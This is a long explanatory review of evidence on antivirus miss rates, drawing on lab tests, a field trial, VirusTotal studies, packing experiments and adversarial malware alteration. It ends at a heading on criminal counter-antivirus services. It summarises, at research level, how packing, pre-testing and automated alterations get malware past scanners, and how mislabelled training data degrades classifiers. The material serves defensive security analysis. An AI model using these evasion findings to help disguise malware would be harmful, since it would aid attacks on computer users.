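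The laboratory recorded that the products stopped 46 of the 90 cases before the malicious program ran, 30 as it started and 4 afterwards. The other 44 of the 90, or 49%, got past the checks on the inactive program, which are the closest equivalent here to a clean scan. The share is still 40% without NetSecurity's product, which relies mostly on watching programs run. At a miss rate of 49%, a clean result cuts the odds that a file is harmful by only about half, compared with about 97% at the average miss rate in the March scan.

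The six business products aren't the same as the 20 in the March test, so a direct comparison would be unfair. AV-Comparatives' *Advanced Threat Protection Test 2025* (2025) allows a better one. It used 15 attacks on each of eight consumer products at their default settings, and the products blocked 107 of 120 cases. Seven of those brands (Avast, AVG, Bitdefender, ESET, G Data, Kaspersky and Norton) were also in the Malware Protection Test of March 2026. They let through 31 of 70,000 samples (0.04%) in March and 10 of 105 attacks (9.5%) in the targeted test, more than 200 times the rate. The tests were about half a year apart and several of the brands share an engine, so the exact ratio means little, but a gap this wide is very unlikely to be due to chance.

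Rare attacks can therefore cause a large share of failures. Suppose that one malicious program in 200 were as hard to stop as these attacks and the rest were like the March samples. If both miss rates stayed the same, that one in 200 would cause about half of all failures. A laboratory that draws its samples from common malware would see very few of these attacks.

### Who entered, and how much 15 attacks can show

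The vendors in the targeted tests had chosen to take part. The business version is an optional addition to the laboratory's main series. Consumer vendors could opt out before the test started, and all but the eight did. AV-Comparatives' *Consumer Malware Protection Test September 2025* (2025), part of the same series, covered 19 products, so about eleven stayed out of the targeted test. The laboratory says that many consumer products do not protect effectively against such attacks, and it gives an award to any that blocks at least 5 of the 15 without blocking harmless activity. If the eleven absent products had each blocked exactly five, the average for all 19 would have been 57% instead of 89%. Nobody knows what they would have scored, but the published average probably overstates how well the market as a whole protects against these attacks.

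Vendors of the business products also chose their own settings. CrowdStrike turned protection up to its maximum and ESET set its responses to "Aggressive", while NetSecurity kept its defaults. A customer with milder settings might get less protection. But the laboratory requires vendors to keep the same settings for its false-alarm and speed tests, so an aggressive setup can lower their scores on those tests. Some vendors had switched off more advanced detection features, perhaps for that reason, and might have scored higher with them on. Four vendors entered both the consumer and business versions of the test and got the same score in each. This is a hint that settings made little difference, though AV-Comparatives advises against comparing the two versions because the products may differ.

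Fifteen attacks is also a small sample. Even if the attacks were a random sample, a product that blocked all 15 could still have a miss rate as high as 18%. They were not random, because one team built them all and reused some tools, so they may provide even less information than 15 independent attacks would. Testing six products yields 90 results, but from the same 15 attacks. AV-Comparatives also runs a larger test of defences against targeted attacks. Its *Endpoint Prevention and Response (EPR) Test 2025* (2025) used 50 scenarios on each of 12 products, and its *Toughest Test Yet* (2026) reports that 11 of 14 products passed the next edition.

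The results also go out of date quickly. After the test, AV-Comparatives gives vendors enough data to confirm the attacks they missed, and it expects that they have since fixed many of those gaps. A product that would now block all 15 attacks may be better at stopping new ones, or its vendor may only have added protection against those 15.

The laboratory did not tell vendors beforehand how the attacks worked. The test was still fixed, because every product faced the same attacks instead of ones tailored to it, but its cases were much harder than those in the Malware Protection Test. An attacker who picked one of the 15 attacks and one of the six business products at random would have succeeded 11% of the time. But an attacker who knew which product the victim had could have tried all 15 on a copy of it first. Three of the six products failed to stop at least one attack, so this attacker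 would have succeeded against half of them without inventing anything new. The test provides no evidence about whether the three products with perfect scores would stop an attacker who kept revising the attacks that failed.

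## Missed malware on real computers and in scan archives

In a laboratory test, the testers know which files are malicious because they chose them. Nobody knows this in advance for computers in everyday use. To estimate an antivirus product's miss rate there, researchers can inspect the computers directly, or they can keep old scan results and check later whether any file that passed has turned out to be malware.

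### Fifty laptops in Montreal

*Technological and Human Factors of Malware Attacks* (Lalonde Lévesque, Chiasson and colleagues, 2018) describes a trial of the first kind, modelled on clinical trials in medicine, that ran from November 2011 to February 2012. The researchers recruited 50 people through posters and newspapers at the Université de Montréal and sold each an identical Windows 7 laptop below the retail price. Anyone who came to all five sessions earned back about what the laptop had cost. The participants kept the laptops afterwards, and the researchers hoped that owning them would encourage people to behave as usual.

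Every laptop ran OfficeScan, a Trend Micro business product that updated itself and scanned the whole computer every day. Participants brought their laptops in for inspection once a month. A researcher used a fixed set of diagnostic tools to list the programs that started automatically, the running processes, the browser add-ons and the files that had changed. The researchers looked up each item in online sources, including VirusTotal, and investigated any that had no rating there.

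Over the four months, the product made 95 distinct detections on 19 laptops, and the researchers found 20 threats it had missed on 10 laptops. That gives a detection rate of 95 out of 115, or 83%. In laboratory tests of the same product from the same period, PC Security Labs measured 99% and AV-Comparatives 98%.

Because the product scanned daily, malware it missed could pass about 30 scans between one inspection and the next. On 31 of the laptops, the product raised no alarm in four months, but at least 4 of those laptops had a threat on them.

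The owners could not reliably tell when their antivirus had missed a threat. In about half of the reports connected with a missed threat, the participant had noticed nothing strange. Participants with a missed threat rated their protection at 7.1 out of 10 on average, compared with 7.8 for those without one, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

### What counted as a threat

Most of the 20 misses were not very serious. The researchers classified 12 as unwanted software, 7 as adware and 1 as a fake antivirus program. The unwanted software and adware were toolbars and other browser add-ons that participants had unknowingly installed. They changed the browser's home page, redirected searches or displayed advertisements. The fake antivirus program was more serious, because it shut down every application except web browsers and asked for payment details. The computer's owner then contacted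 the researchers.

Without the 12 pieces of unwanted software, the detection rate rises to 95 out of 103, or 92%, the figure Lalonde Lévesque and colleagues give in their conclusion. They also say it was unclear whether the adware was malicious. If the missed adware is also excluded, only one miss remains and the rate is 99%, the same as in the laboratory. Any adware among the 95 detections should be excluded too, but there was little of it. So the finding that the product did worse in everyday use depends largely on whether programs such as toolbars that redirect searches count as threats.

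The researchers rescanned the 19 captured files several months after the trial, and the product still flagged none of them. Trend Micro may have decided that these programs weren't malware, in which case the misses reflect a policy more than a failure to recognise the files. The owners might not have agreed with that policy.

The sample is also small. If the threats had been independent, 8 misses in 103 would be consistent with a true miss rate from about 4% to 15%. They weren't independent, since one participant's laptop accounted for 28 of the 95 detections, so the real uncertainty is larger. Some of those detections may have been false alarms, which would make the true detection rate lower. The inspections may also have overlooked malware, and the researchers acknowledge that "we do not have absolute ground truth". Inspections are more likely to miss a program that steals passwords than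 an advertising toolbar, because the password stealer is more likely to be hidden. The trial wasn't designed to study targeted attacks.

Trend Micro helped pay for the project. That is a reason for caution, although its product did worse in the project than in laboratory tests.

The trial is better evidence about base rates, which differed greatly between participants. Of the 14 who used peer-to-peer file sharing, 12 encountered at least one threat, blocked or missed, compared with 11 of the other 36. Participants who rated themselves highly skilled with computers were also more likely to encounter a threat, perhaps because they used their computers more or took more risks. A clean scan should therefore be less reassuring on a file-sharer's laptop than on most of the others.

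Lalonde Lévesque, Fernandez and colleagues presented a much larger comparison at the Virus Bulletin conference in 2016. They used data from Windows Defender and from Microsoft's Malicious Software Removal Tool, which looks for common malware on Windows computers whatever antivirus product their owners use. The ranking of products changed with the users' age, gender and socio-economic status, so a single overall ranking can be misleading even when it is based on real computers. But the comparison could count malware as missed only if Microsoft's tools recognised it, whereas the Montreal researchers could investigate a file that no tool had flagged.

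### Attacks that came to light years later

A security company that keeps records of its customers' files can look back through those records once it learns that a file was malicious. In *Investigating Zero-Day Attacks*, Bilge and Dumitras (2013) did this with data from Symantec, the company behind Norton Antivirus. They were looking for zero-day attacks, which exploit a software flaw before anyone has publicly disclosed it.

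The researchers took a public list of disclosed flaws and looked up which malware Symantec had linked to each one. From Symantec's detection reports, they collected the fingerprints of the files involved. They then searched for those fingerprints in a separate record of programs, harmless or not, that consenting customers had downloaded since February 2008. The record covered about 300 million files on 11 million computers. If one of the malicious files appeared there before the flaw's disclosure date, attackers had already been exploiting the flaw by then.

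Bilge and Dumitras found 18 flaws that attackers had exploited before disclosure, including 11 that nobody had previously linked to zero-day attacks. The attacks went on for an average of 312 days before disclosure, with a range of 19 days to 30 months. These figures are minimums, because an attack could have begun before the records did.

During that time, a signature scan would have had no signature to match, although other layers of an antivirus product might have stopped some of the attacks. The attacks probably had little effect on the average miss rate, since 15 of the 18 flaws each affected fewer than 1,000 of the 11 million computers. For the few people who were targeted, a clean signature scan would have been misleading for most of a year.

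Symantec's analysts had listed 43 zero-day flaws from the same four years, and the method missed about eight of them each year. Some of the missed flaws involved targeted attacks, or malicious files that weren't programs.

### VirusTotal as a source of evidence

Most later studies of old scans use the verdicts that VirusTotal stores, which can be out of date. VirusTotal does not rescan files regularly, only when a user requests it, according to *Maat* (2020). *Rank-1 Similarity Matrix Decomposition For Modeling Changes in Antivirus Consensus Through Time* (2022) uses 25 million reports that researchers downloaded between December 2015 and May 2016, but the oldest scans date from May 2006. Someone who looks up a file without requesting a new scan could see a clean result that is years old.

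*Towards Accurate Labeling of Android Apps for Reliable Malware Detection* (2020) found that VirusTotal also adds engines to an app's reports and removes others, including some that had labelled the app correctly. An app can therefore go from four detections to three without any engine changing its verdict.

Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2012), in *Diverse Protection Systems for Improving Security*, point out that submitting a file to VirusTotal also affects later results, because the site shares samples with all the vendors, which improves their detection rates. Researchers who use the site to measure how long vendors take to detect new malware are therefore measuring only files the vendors already have. Detection could take much longer for a file that an attacker sends to one victim and nobody uploads.

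People still used VirusTotal to judge antivirus products despite these difficulties. In 2012 the security company Imperva collected 80 new viruses from criminal forums and infected servers and submitted them to the site weekly for six weeks. It concluded that "the average detection rate of a newly created virus is 0%" and that it typically took four weeks for a quarter of vendors to detect one. Imperva recommended keeping antivirus software but spending more on other defences.

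Antivirus researchers objected to Imperva's report. In Infosecurity Magazine's *AV 'provides insufficient protection' claims new report*, David Emm of Kaspersky says the engines on VirusTotal aren't necessarily the vendors' latest, and the site shows detection by signature but not by a program's behaviour. He also says vendors don't want to help malware writers test their work on a site that anyone can use. David Harley of ESET says VirusTotal was never meant for testing antivirus products and the report has "more than a whiff of marketing".

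In 2015, Virus Bulletin agreed that treating antivirus software as complete protection is dangerous. But it warned that misread VirusTotal scores give people "a false sense of insecurity" and might lead some of them not to install an antivirus product.

The critics are right that Imperva's figures don't show how many of the 80 viruses would have infected a protected computer. In AV-Comparatives' March 2026 test, the full products missed far fewer samples than their scans alone did. But the critics' objections matter less for people who rely only on the scan, such as someone who forwards an attachment because its VirusTotal page is clean. For them, the main weakness of Imperva's report is that it covers only 80 programs, which Imperva sought out in places where criminals trade new malware.

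Algaith, Gashi and colleagues (2016) also tested one part of the critics' case directly in *Comparing Detection Capabilities of AntiVirus Products*. They gave the same 3,605 malware samples to nine vendors' VirusTotal engines and to the full products from the vendors' own websites, and repeated the scans daily for a month at the end of 2013. The VirusTotal version had the higher detection rate for seven of the nine vendors. Over all the scans, the VirusTotal versions missed 1.3% and the full products missed 1.5%.

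Individual vendors differed much more. On first inspection, McAfee's full product missed 195 samples and its VirusTotal engine missed 67. AVG's full product missed 2 and its VirusTotal engine missed 62. McAfee's full product flagged 21 of the samples 22 or 23 days later than its VirusTotal engine did. Algaith and colleagues suspect that vendors worried about false alarms test new signatures on VirusTotal before sending them to customers.

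The study recorded whether each version detected a sample, but didn't separately test how well the full products stop malware once it runs. So Virus Bulletin could still be right that VirusTotal scores understate protection. But the results make it harder to dismiss a miss on VirusTotal by arguing that the vendor's full product has a better scanner.

### The first thirty days

In *We Need to Talk About AntiViruses* (2020), Botacin, Ceschin and colleagues examined how verdicts on a file change after its first scan. They collected malware between August 2017 and December 2018 from a worldwide repository and from a Brazilian team that responds to computer security incidents. When a file was new to VirusTotal, they submitted it every day for 30 days and forced a fresh scan each time.

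The researchers then took the Windows programs that engines were flagging on day 30 and looked back at the earlier results. On the day of the first scan, fewer than half of these programs were flagged by even one engine. In the worldwide collection, the share reached 55% within four days but only about 65% by day 23, then 100% on day 29. The low starting share is more informative than the eventual 100%, because selecting programs flagged on day 30 meant the share was bound to reach 100% by that day.

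The change was much smaller by another measure in the same study: detection rates rose by up to 10% over the month. Both results can be right if most of the late detections came from a few engines. The engines did disagree a great deal, and only a tenth of them detected every sample by the end of the month.

More than half of the samples also lost a detection from at least one engine at some point during the month, and every engine was affected. In over 90% of these cases, the sample's detection rate had fully recovered by day 30. Botacin and colleagues suggest that changes to heuristics may be responsible, since an update that catches new files can also stop a product from catching old ones.

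Rescanning a file after a few weeks is therefore worthwhile, but a clean rescan shouldn't cancel an earlier alarm. The vendor may have corrected a false alarm or accidentally stopped detecting real malware, and the scan result alone doesn't show which.

The engines also detected a smaller share of the Brazilian samples, three-quarters of which were banking malware, than of the worldwide ones. A miss rate from a worldwide collection would therefore be too low for an office in São Paulo. The engines were also worse at recognising malicious web pages than malicious programs.

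Botacin and colleagues acknowledge the drawbacks of using VirusTotal to compare products. They ran some of the products on their own computers as a check and say the results agreed.

### Asking several engines

When one engine misses a file, another may catch it. Bishop and colleagues measured how much this helps, using 1,599 malware samples from 2008. The samples came from honeypots, which are decoy computers left exposed to attack. The researchers submitted each sample to 32 engines on VirusTotal every day for up to 30 days. No engine caught every sample on every day, though the best failed in only 0.03% of its scans. The researchers dropped the six engines that failed in more than 10% of their scans, because including bad engines would exaggerate the benefit of adding others.

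They then tried every possible combination of the remaining 26. Of the 325 pairs, 80 caught everything, meaning that at least one engine in the pair flagged every sample on every day. Larger sets did better, provided that one alarm was enough:

| Engines in the set | Sets that caught everything when one alarm was enough | Sets that caught everything when a majority had to agree |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 52% | 4.6% |
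| 5 | 87% | 4.9% |
| 9 | 99.7% | 5.4% |
| 15 | 100% | 5.3% |

Requiring a majority of engines to flag a file loses nearly all of the benefit of combining them, because only a few engines flag the hard-to-detect files. Requiring two alarms loses less. Under that rule, sets needed eight engines for about 90% of them to catch everything, compared with five when a single alarm was enough.

All of the samples were malicious, so the study couldn't measure false alarms, which would increase with every engine added. If 15 engines each had a 1% false-alarm rate and made their mistakes independently, 14% of harmless files would be flagged by at least one engine.

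On average, a pair of engines missed about a tenth as many samples as a single engine. If the engines' misses had been independent, a pair would have missed less than a twentieth as many. Engines tend to miss the same files, and some samples were nearly as hard for the ten best engines as for all 32.

The honeypot samples came only from attackers who broke into any vulnerable computer they could find, and many may have been altered copies of the same few programs. If an attacker had already tested a file against all 15 engines in a set, 15 clean results might be no more reassuring than one.

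### Files that about 70 engines passed

*EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025) includes a collection of malware that every engine on VirusTotal initially missed. The full dataset contains 3,238,315 files for training and testing malware classifiers. Each day from September 24, 2023 to December 14, 2024, the researchers identified files submitted to VirusTotal for the first time. They retrieved verdicts from about 70 antivirus products within 24 hours, then checked again at least 90 days after the first submission. They made sure any file that looked harmless had been rescanned at least 30 days after it first appeared.

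The researchers used the later verdicts to label a file malicious if at least five products from unrelated vendors flagged it and harmless if none did. They discarded the files in between and removed near-duplicates within each week.

The main part of the dataset contains equal numbers of malicious and harmless files. The 2,626,000 files from the first 52 weeks are for training classifiers, and the 606,000 files from the last 12 weeks are for testing them. A separate "challenge set" contains 6,315 malicious files that no product flagged at first but at least five flagged later.

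Joyce and colleagues trained a standard classifier that combines the results of hundreds of simple decision trees. Much like an ordinary scan, it examines a file's contents without running the file. With the threshold set to allow a 1% false-alarm rate, it detected 94.48% of the malware in the ordinary test set and would have passed about 16,700 of the 303,000 malicious files.

The researchers don't give a detection rate for the challenge set at the same threshold. Their main measure is the area under the precision-recall curve, where precision is the share of flagged files that are malicious and recall is the detection rate. The area is roughly the average precision as the threshold falls and the classifier catches more of the malware. A perfect classifier scores 1, and this one scored 0.9971 on the ordinary test set and 0.5722 on the challenge set.

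Part of the drop comes from the different mix of files in the two tests. Half of the files in the ordinary test set are malicious. For the challenge test, the researchers combined the 6,315 malicious files with the 303,000 harmless ones from the ordinary test set, so 2% of the files were malicious. A classifier that guessed at random would score about 0.5 on the ordinary test and 0.02 on the challenge test.

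Another measure, which doesn't depend on the mix of malicious and harmless files, is how often the classifier gives a randomly chosen malicious file a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. It did so 99.7% of the time on the ordinary test set and 95.4% on the challenge set, so it ranked pairs wrongly about 15 times as often on the challenge set. Joyce and colleagues consider this measure too generous when harmless files greatly outnumber malicious ones, because even a small false-alarm rate then produces more false alarms than detections. But the challenge files were harder for the classifier by both measures.

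Newness doesn't seem to fully explain why the classifier had trouble with the files that all the antivirus products missed. In another test, the researchers used 2,709 malicious files from 75 families that were absent from the training data. Less than 1% of the test files were malicious, which should make a high score harder to achieve, yet the classifier scored 0.8992. It did better on files from these unfamiliar families than on the files the antivirus products had all missed.

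So a new classifier helps with those files, but less than you would expect from its score on ordinary malware. An organisation that adds one more scanner to the dozens on VirusTotal should judge it by how well it detects malware the others miss, which can be measured with the challenge set.

The challenge set can't show how often malware gets past every engine at first. Comparing its 6,315 files with the 1.6 million malicious files in the main dataset would be misleading, because the researchers capped the number of files they took each week for the main dataset but made the challenge set as large as they could. They describe complete misses as rare, but Botacin and colleagues found that more than half of the programs they followed had no detection on the first day, and Imperva reported almost no detections. These differences probably come largely from where each group got its files. People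 send VirusTotal all kinds of malware, while Imperva searched criminal forums for the newest programs it could find.

### Malware that nobody has found

The challenge set contains only files that antivirus products eventually detected. If a malicious file had also passed the rescan, the researchers would have labelled it harmless, and classifiers would have been penalized for flagging it and credited for missing it. Such files may also be in the training data, where they would train classifiers to treat similar malware as safe.

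The same problem makes miss rates from scan archives too low. Suppose that 1,000 malicious files arrive, and a scanner flags 900 on the first day. Vendors later recognise another 60, and nobody ever recognises the last 40. The scanner's true miss rate is 10%. Researchers working from the archive know of only 960 malicious files, of which the scanner missed 60, so they calculate a miss rate of 6.25%. In general, if m is the true miss rate and u is the share of malicious files that the scanner misses and nobody ever finds, the rate in the archive is

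(m − u) / (1 − u)

The archive contains no information about u. If no vendor ever recognised any of the 100 files the scanner missed, the archive would show a miss rate of zero.

Waiting longer before labelling files helps with malware that vendors are slow to recognise. It doesn't help with a file that nobody has reason to examine again, such as one made for a single victim who never noticed the attack. Bilge and Dumitras looked back over several years, but they too could find only attacks that used flaws somebody eventually disclosed.

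Researchers can avoid the problem if they have other evidence that a file is malicious. Bishop and colleagues knew their samples were malicious because attackers had forced them onto decoy computers, and the Brazilian incident team had labelled its samples before Botacin and colleagues scanned them. In both cases, a file would have counted as a miss even if no engine ever flagged it. But a decoy computer catches only malware that attackers send to strangers' computers, and an incident team sees only what someone has reported or its sensors have picked up.

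## Experiments with packed and altered programs

Researchers can also take programs known to be malicious or harmless, change one thing in each, and scan them again. Packing is a convenient change to study because a packed program still does what it did before. If a scanner flags a malicious program but not its packed copy, packing caused the miss.

Researchers decide how many files to pack in these experiments, so the results can't show how often attackers pack theirs. Most of the experiments also test only the scan of an unopened file, without the protections that act once a program runs.

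### The same files before and after packing

In *Static Malware Detection & Subterfuge* (2018), Fleshman, Raff and colleagues scanned about 80,000 files, half of them malicious, with four commercial antivirus products and two machine-learned classifiers. They then packed the files with a popular free packer and scanned them again. The paper does not name the products because their licences forbid naming them in a published comparison.

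| Detector | Malware missed, before | Malware missed, after | Harmless files flagged, before | Harmless files flagged, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product 1 | 0.5% | 39.2% | 5.7% | 3.0% |
| Product 2 | 35.1% | 43.5% | 0.6% | 0.7% |
| Product 3 | 19.5% | 42.4% | 1.5% | 0.9% |
| Product 4 | 8.1% | 4.8% | 6.2% | 6.6% |
| Byte-sequence classifier | 1.3% | 5.0% | 7.9% | 25.2% |
| Neural network | 2.8% | 7.8% | 9.3% | 31.9% |

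Three of the four products missed more malware after packing, and Product 1 changed the most. If 1% of scanned files were harmful, about 1 in 18,700 of the files it passed would be harmful before packing, compared with 1 in 250 afterwards. Product 4 did slightly better on packed malware, which Fleshman and colleagues take as evidence that the product can unpack files made with this packer.

The vendors had probably seen much of this malware before, since it had been in circulation for some time. Product 1 may have had signatures for these exact files, which packing made useless. If so, packing would lower its detection rate less on malware new to the vendor, because that rate would have been lower to begin with. The researchers also switched off any online feature that might have uploaded their files, so the products ran without some of their normal capabilities.

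Packing made the two learned classifiers miss only 4 or 5 percentage points more malware, but it more than tripled their false-alarm rates. Fleshman and colleagues suspect this happened because most of the packed files in the training data were malicious.

### Packing as a misleading sign

Aghakhani, Gritti and colleagues (2020), in *When Malware is Packin' Heat*, tested that explanation by controlling which packed files they used to train a classifier. They gathered real-world Windows programs from a security vendor and a public research collection, and discarded any that their sources disagreed about. To identify packed programs, they ran them and watched for unpacking, and also searched for traces of known packers. The final collection had 50,724 programs, of which 33,681 were malicious and packed, 12,647 were harmless and packed, and 4,396 were harmless and not packed.

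The researchers then made a laboratory collection of 341,444 packed files by running these programs through nine free or commercial packers and a tenth that they wrote themselves. They used the same packers on malicious and harmless programs, so the choice of packer did not reveal which programs were malicious. About 95% of the copies behaved like the originals when run. All of the malware and three-quarters of the harmless programs had already been packed once, so this collection is better for comparing packers than for comparing packed files with unpacked ones.

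In one experiment, the researchers trained a classifier on packed malware and unpacked harmless programs. On new files of the same two kinds, it missed 3.8% of the malware and falsely flagged 2.6% of the harmless programs. But it flagged 23.4% of harmless programs that were packed. The effect was far stronger with files from the laboratory packers, where a classifier trained without packed harmless programs flagged 99.8% of the packed harmless programs it was tested on. The figure fell to 16% when all the harmless programs in the training data were packed.

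In another experiment, the researchers trained a classifier on harmless programs packed with four of the packers and malicious programs packed with the other five, then tested it with the packers swapped. However they divided the packers, its accuracy was at most 12.6%, compared with 50% for guessing, because it had learned to recognise the packer instead of the malware.

Packing is a weak sign that a real-world file is malicious. Aghakhani and colleagues examined three years of a vendor's records and found that 75% of malicious files were packed, as were up to half of harmless ones. If half of harmless files are packed, learning that a file is packed multiplies the odds that it is harmful by only 1.5.

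Commercial products seemed to give packing much more weight than that. In February 2019, the researchers submitted 6,000 malicious and 6,000 harmless programs packed with each packer to VirusTotal. They looked at six engines that, according to their makers or VirusTotal, applied machine learning to unopened files. These engines flagged 66% to 91% of the malicious programs and 67% to 92% of the harmless ones, depending on the engine and the packer.

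Each engine flagged harmful and harmless files at almost the same rate, so a clean result was nearly worthless. It multiplied the odds that a file was harmful by between 0.93 and 1.10, where 1 means no information. Someone who saw only the miss rates, which ranged from 9% to 34%, would have thought that a clean result removed at least two-thirds of the risk. That would be roughly right with a false-alarm rate of a few per cent, but a rate of 80% makes a clean result much weaker evidence of safety.

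These engines probably do better on the packed software that people download, since their commercial versions may be less aggressive and a popular program has a history that the researchers' newly packed copies lacked. Still, the finding is a problem for anyone who uses VirusTotal verdicts to decide which files are malicious. When the researchers packed 613 programs from a new Windows installation with one commercial packer, more than ten engines flagged 564 of them. Such files could easily enter a training set as malware, and a classifier trained on it would learn the same mistake.

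### Packers missing from the training data

Aghakhani and colleagues also varied whether the classifier had seen a packer before:

| Training files | Test files | Malware missed | Harmless files flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| One laboratory packer | Same packer | 2.7–8.9% | 3.5–9.9% |
| Eight laboratory packers | The ninth | 2.0–4.5% | 5.2–83.1% |
| Real-world files | Laboratory packers | 0–1.7% | 43.4–100% |
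| Laboratory packers | Real-world packed files | 41.8% | 7.3% |

The low error rates in the top row show that a classifier can still work on packed files, contrary to what many people assumed. Ordinary packers leave parts of the original file readable, and those parts can help to separate malicious files from harmless ones even when they have little to do with what the program does.

An unfamiliar packer caused mainly false alarms in the second and third rows and mainly misses in the last. The misses matter most to someone with a clean result. At those rates, a clean result would cut the odds of harm by only a little more than half. Aghakhani and colleagues point out that malware authors often prefer customised packers, which a classifier trained on nine standard ones won't have seen. But the real-world files also differed from the laboratory files in other ways, so this comparison can't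 show that new packers caused all the misses.

*Packing Induced Bias in Deep Learning Malware Classifiers* (Kalapala and Zhang, 2026) reports the same weakness in a neural network that examines files as images. The network did well on files packed with packers from its training data, but its performance dropped sharply on files packed with others.

The researchers used their own packer to test the extreme case, in which none of the original program is readable until it runs. A classifier trained and tested on these files was right 73% of the time, using incidental clues such as file size. Without those clues, it did no better than guessing. A scanner that examines files without running them must then either flag everything made with such a packer or let through the malware packed with it.

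### A study that found no effect

Dambra, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Decoding the Secrets of Machine Learning in Windows Malware Classification*, reached a more reassuring conclusion. They collected 67,000 malware samples, 100 from each of 670 families, along with 16,611 harmless programs. Their classifier examined files without running them and was correct about 96% of the time. It did no worse on families with more packed samples (the correlation between packing and accuracy was only 0.015). It had more trouble with new malware than with packed malware, detecting only 81.5% of samples from families that weren't in its training data.

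This is consistent with the top row of the table above. The classifier's training data covered 670 families and included samples packed with the common packers, and its test samples came from the same families. Aghakhani and colleagues also found few misses when the packer had appeared in the training data.

The correlation also covers only malware. A classifier that treated packing itself as a sign of malice would do very well on packed malware but would wrongly flag packed harmless programs, which the correlation leaves out. Dambra and colleagues didn't pack any programs themselves. They compared malware families that differ in many ways besides packing, and some of those differences could have hidden an effect of packing.

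Custom packers are another reason for caution, because tools that detect packing may not recognise them. Dambra and colleagues found known packers or similar protection tools in 22% of their samples, but they say the true share is certainly higher for this reason. In the earlier study, Aghakhani and colleagues could match only about a fifth of their packed files to a known packer. They also examined by hand 20 malicious files in which their tools had found no packing, and found that 18 were packed.

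Zhong, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Validation of Packer Identification Tools*, measured how often such tools fail. They confirmed that files were packed by unpacking them, then tested 17 widely available tools on them. On average, the tools that only report whether a file is packed detected 63.6% of the packed files, and those that name the packer named it correctly for 44.8%. The tools may well do worse on custom packers, since the study could include only files that some available program could unpack.

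The "unpacked" samples in Dambra and colleagues' study probably included many with custom packers. Their result is good evidence that common packers don't defeat a classifier trained on programs packed with them, but it is little evidence about custom packers. They suggest that some of the families their classifier found hardest may use packers their tools didn't recognise.

Better-balanced training data reduces false alarms on packed software, but it doesn't ensure that a classifier learns to recognise malicious behaviour. *Beyond the Wrapper* reused Aghakhani and colleagues' real-world files to train classifiers on six mixtures, in which the packed share of the harmless programs ranged from zero to 100%. Every classifier was more than 90% accurate. With no packed harmless programs, the classifiers relied largely on traces of the software used to build a program, which packing tends to hide.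 As the packed share rose, they switched to other clues, mainly traces of publishers' digital signatures. Between 85% and 90% of the most important features had nothing to do with malicious behaviour. These clues may work well on similar files, but high accuracy based on them is a poor guide to how the classifier will handle malware that lacks them.

### Malware altered to pass a classifier

The packing experiments make the same change to every file, however the scanner responds. In an adversarial evaluation, researchers alter malware to try to get it past a detector, usually checking the results as they go. This adaptive testing is closer to what attackers do when they test malware against scanners before releasing it.

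The best-balanced classifier that Aghakhani and colleagues could train missed 5.3% of malware in an ordinary test. They then altered the 2,494 malicious programs it had caught, without changing what the programs did. The classifier passed 2,483 of the altered programs, or 99.6%. It rated 1,966 of them harmless with more than 90% confidence, so most would still have passed after a modest change to its threshold.

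Fleshman and colleagues got almost the opposite result for their two learned classifiers. They applied up to ten small, random changes to each of 1,000 malicious files, scanning after each change and stopping if the file passed. Only 3 files got past one classifier and 20 got past the other. The commercial products did much worse, with 783 files getting past Product 1, 215 past Product 4, and 130 past Product 3.

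The experiments differ mainly in how much the testers knew. Aghakhani and colleagues had studied the classifier they were trying to defeat, while Fleshman and colleagues made changes blindly. A detector's resistance to random changes is therefore weak evidence that it would resist an attacker who has studied it. The antivirus products' results are worrying for a different reason, since these attackers did not need to know how the products worked and only had to be able to scan a file several times.

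In the largest of these evaluations, *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (2026), Košťál and Jureček used several automated tools to alter two collections of real malware, one sorted by family and the other by type. Their main target was a classifier trained on EMBER, the 2018 predecessor of EMBER2024.

| Collection | Originals EMBER detected | Of those, passed after alteration |
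|---|---|---|
| By family | 18,750 of 44,607 (42.1%) | 18,441 (98.4%) |
| By type | 25,204 of 34,327 (73.4%) | 23,239 (92.2%) |

These pass rates are high partly because the researchers generally kept whichever altered version of a program EMBER rated least suspicious. An attacker who pre-tests would do the same, so the rates are a reasonable guide to what such an attacker could achieve against this one classifier. But they probably overstate how often working malware would pass, because the tools are meant to preserve what a program does but sometimes break it, and Košťál and Jureček didn't check whether the altered programs still ran.

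EMBER was also an easy target, but the tools had relatively little success against EMBER2024's classifier, which detected 97.6% of the original files in the family collection. On VirusTotal, some of the 70 engines were highly vulnerable, but most of the ten leading products the researchers singled out resisted the alterations well. Files altered to evade EMBER were especially unlikely to get past those products, so an attacker who tests files beforehand against the wrong detector may gain little.

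### What retraining recovers

When a detector misses altered malware, its developers can add examples to the training data. To test how much this could help, Fleshman and colleagues added malicious functions to 13,560 harmless programs. Five of the six detectors they tested flagged the altered programs hardly more often than the originals. Product 4 did best but still missed about two-thirds of them. The researchers then trained a new classifier to recognise files altered in this way, and it was 97.6% accurate. The alteration had left detectable traces, but the earlier classifiers had seen too few examples to learn them.

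Fleshman and colleagues caution that this kind of training may help only against the alteration it uses. Testing a detector with an alteration it was trained on does not show how well it would handle a new one.

Košťál and Jureček examined retraining in more detail. For each collection, they first trained a new classifier on the original data, without any altered files. These classifiers missed 26.1% of the altered malware in the family collection and 72.9% in the type collection. Adding correctly labeled altered malware to the training data lowered both rates. The altered files used for testing were new to the classifiers but made with the same tools as those used for training, so the improvement may not extend to other methods of altering malware.

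Whether retraining helped depended on the labels. The researchers labelled some of the added malware as harmless to simulate a company that takes its labels from another detector, which will miss some altered malware. In the family collection, retraining still helped when 10% of the added files were mislabelled, but did harm at 20% or more. When all the added files were mislabelled and made up only 0.5% of the training data, the share of altered malware that passed rose from 26.1% to 92.8%.

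An ordinary test would not have revealed the damage. On the original test files, the classifier's F1 score, which combines its detection rate with the share of its alarms that are correct, was 0.996 both before and after the mislabelled files were added.

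## Criminal services for testing malware against antivirus

Fleshman and colleagues got most of their altered malware past one antivirus product because they could scan each file again after every change. Criminals have been able to buy this kind of repeated scanning since at least 2009, from what police call counter-antivirus services. These services scan a customer's file with many antivirus products and report which ones flag it. Most of the public evidence about them comes from the prosecution of the people behind one service, Scan4You, and the seizure of another, AVCheck.

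### What Scan4You sold

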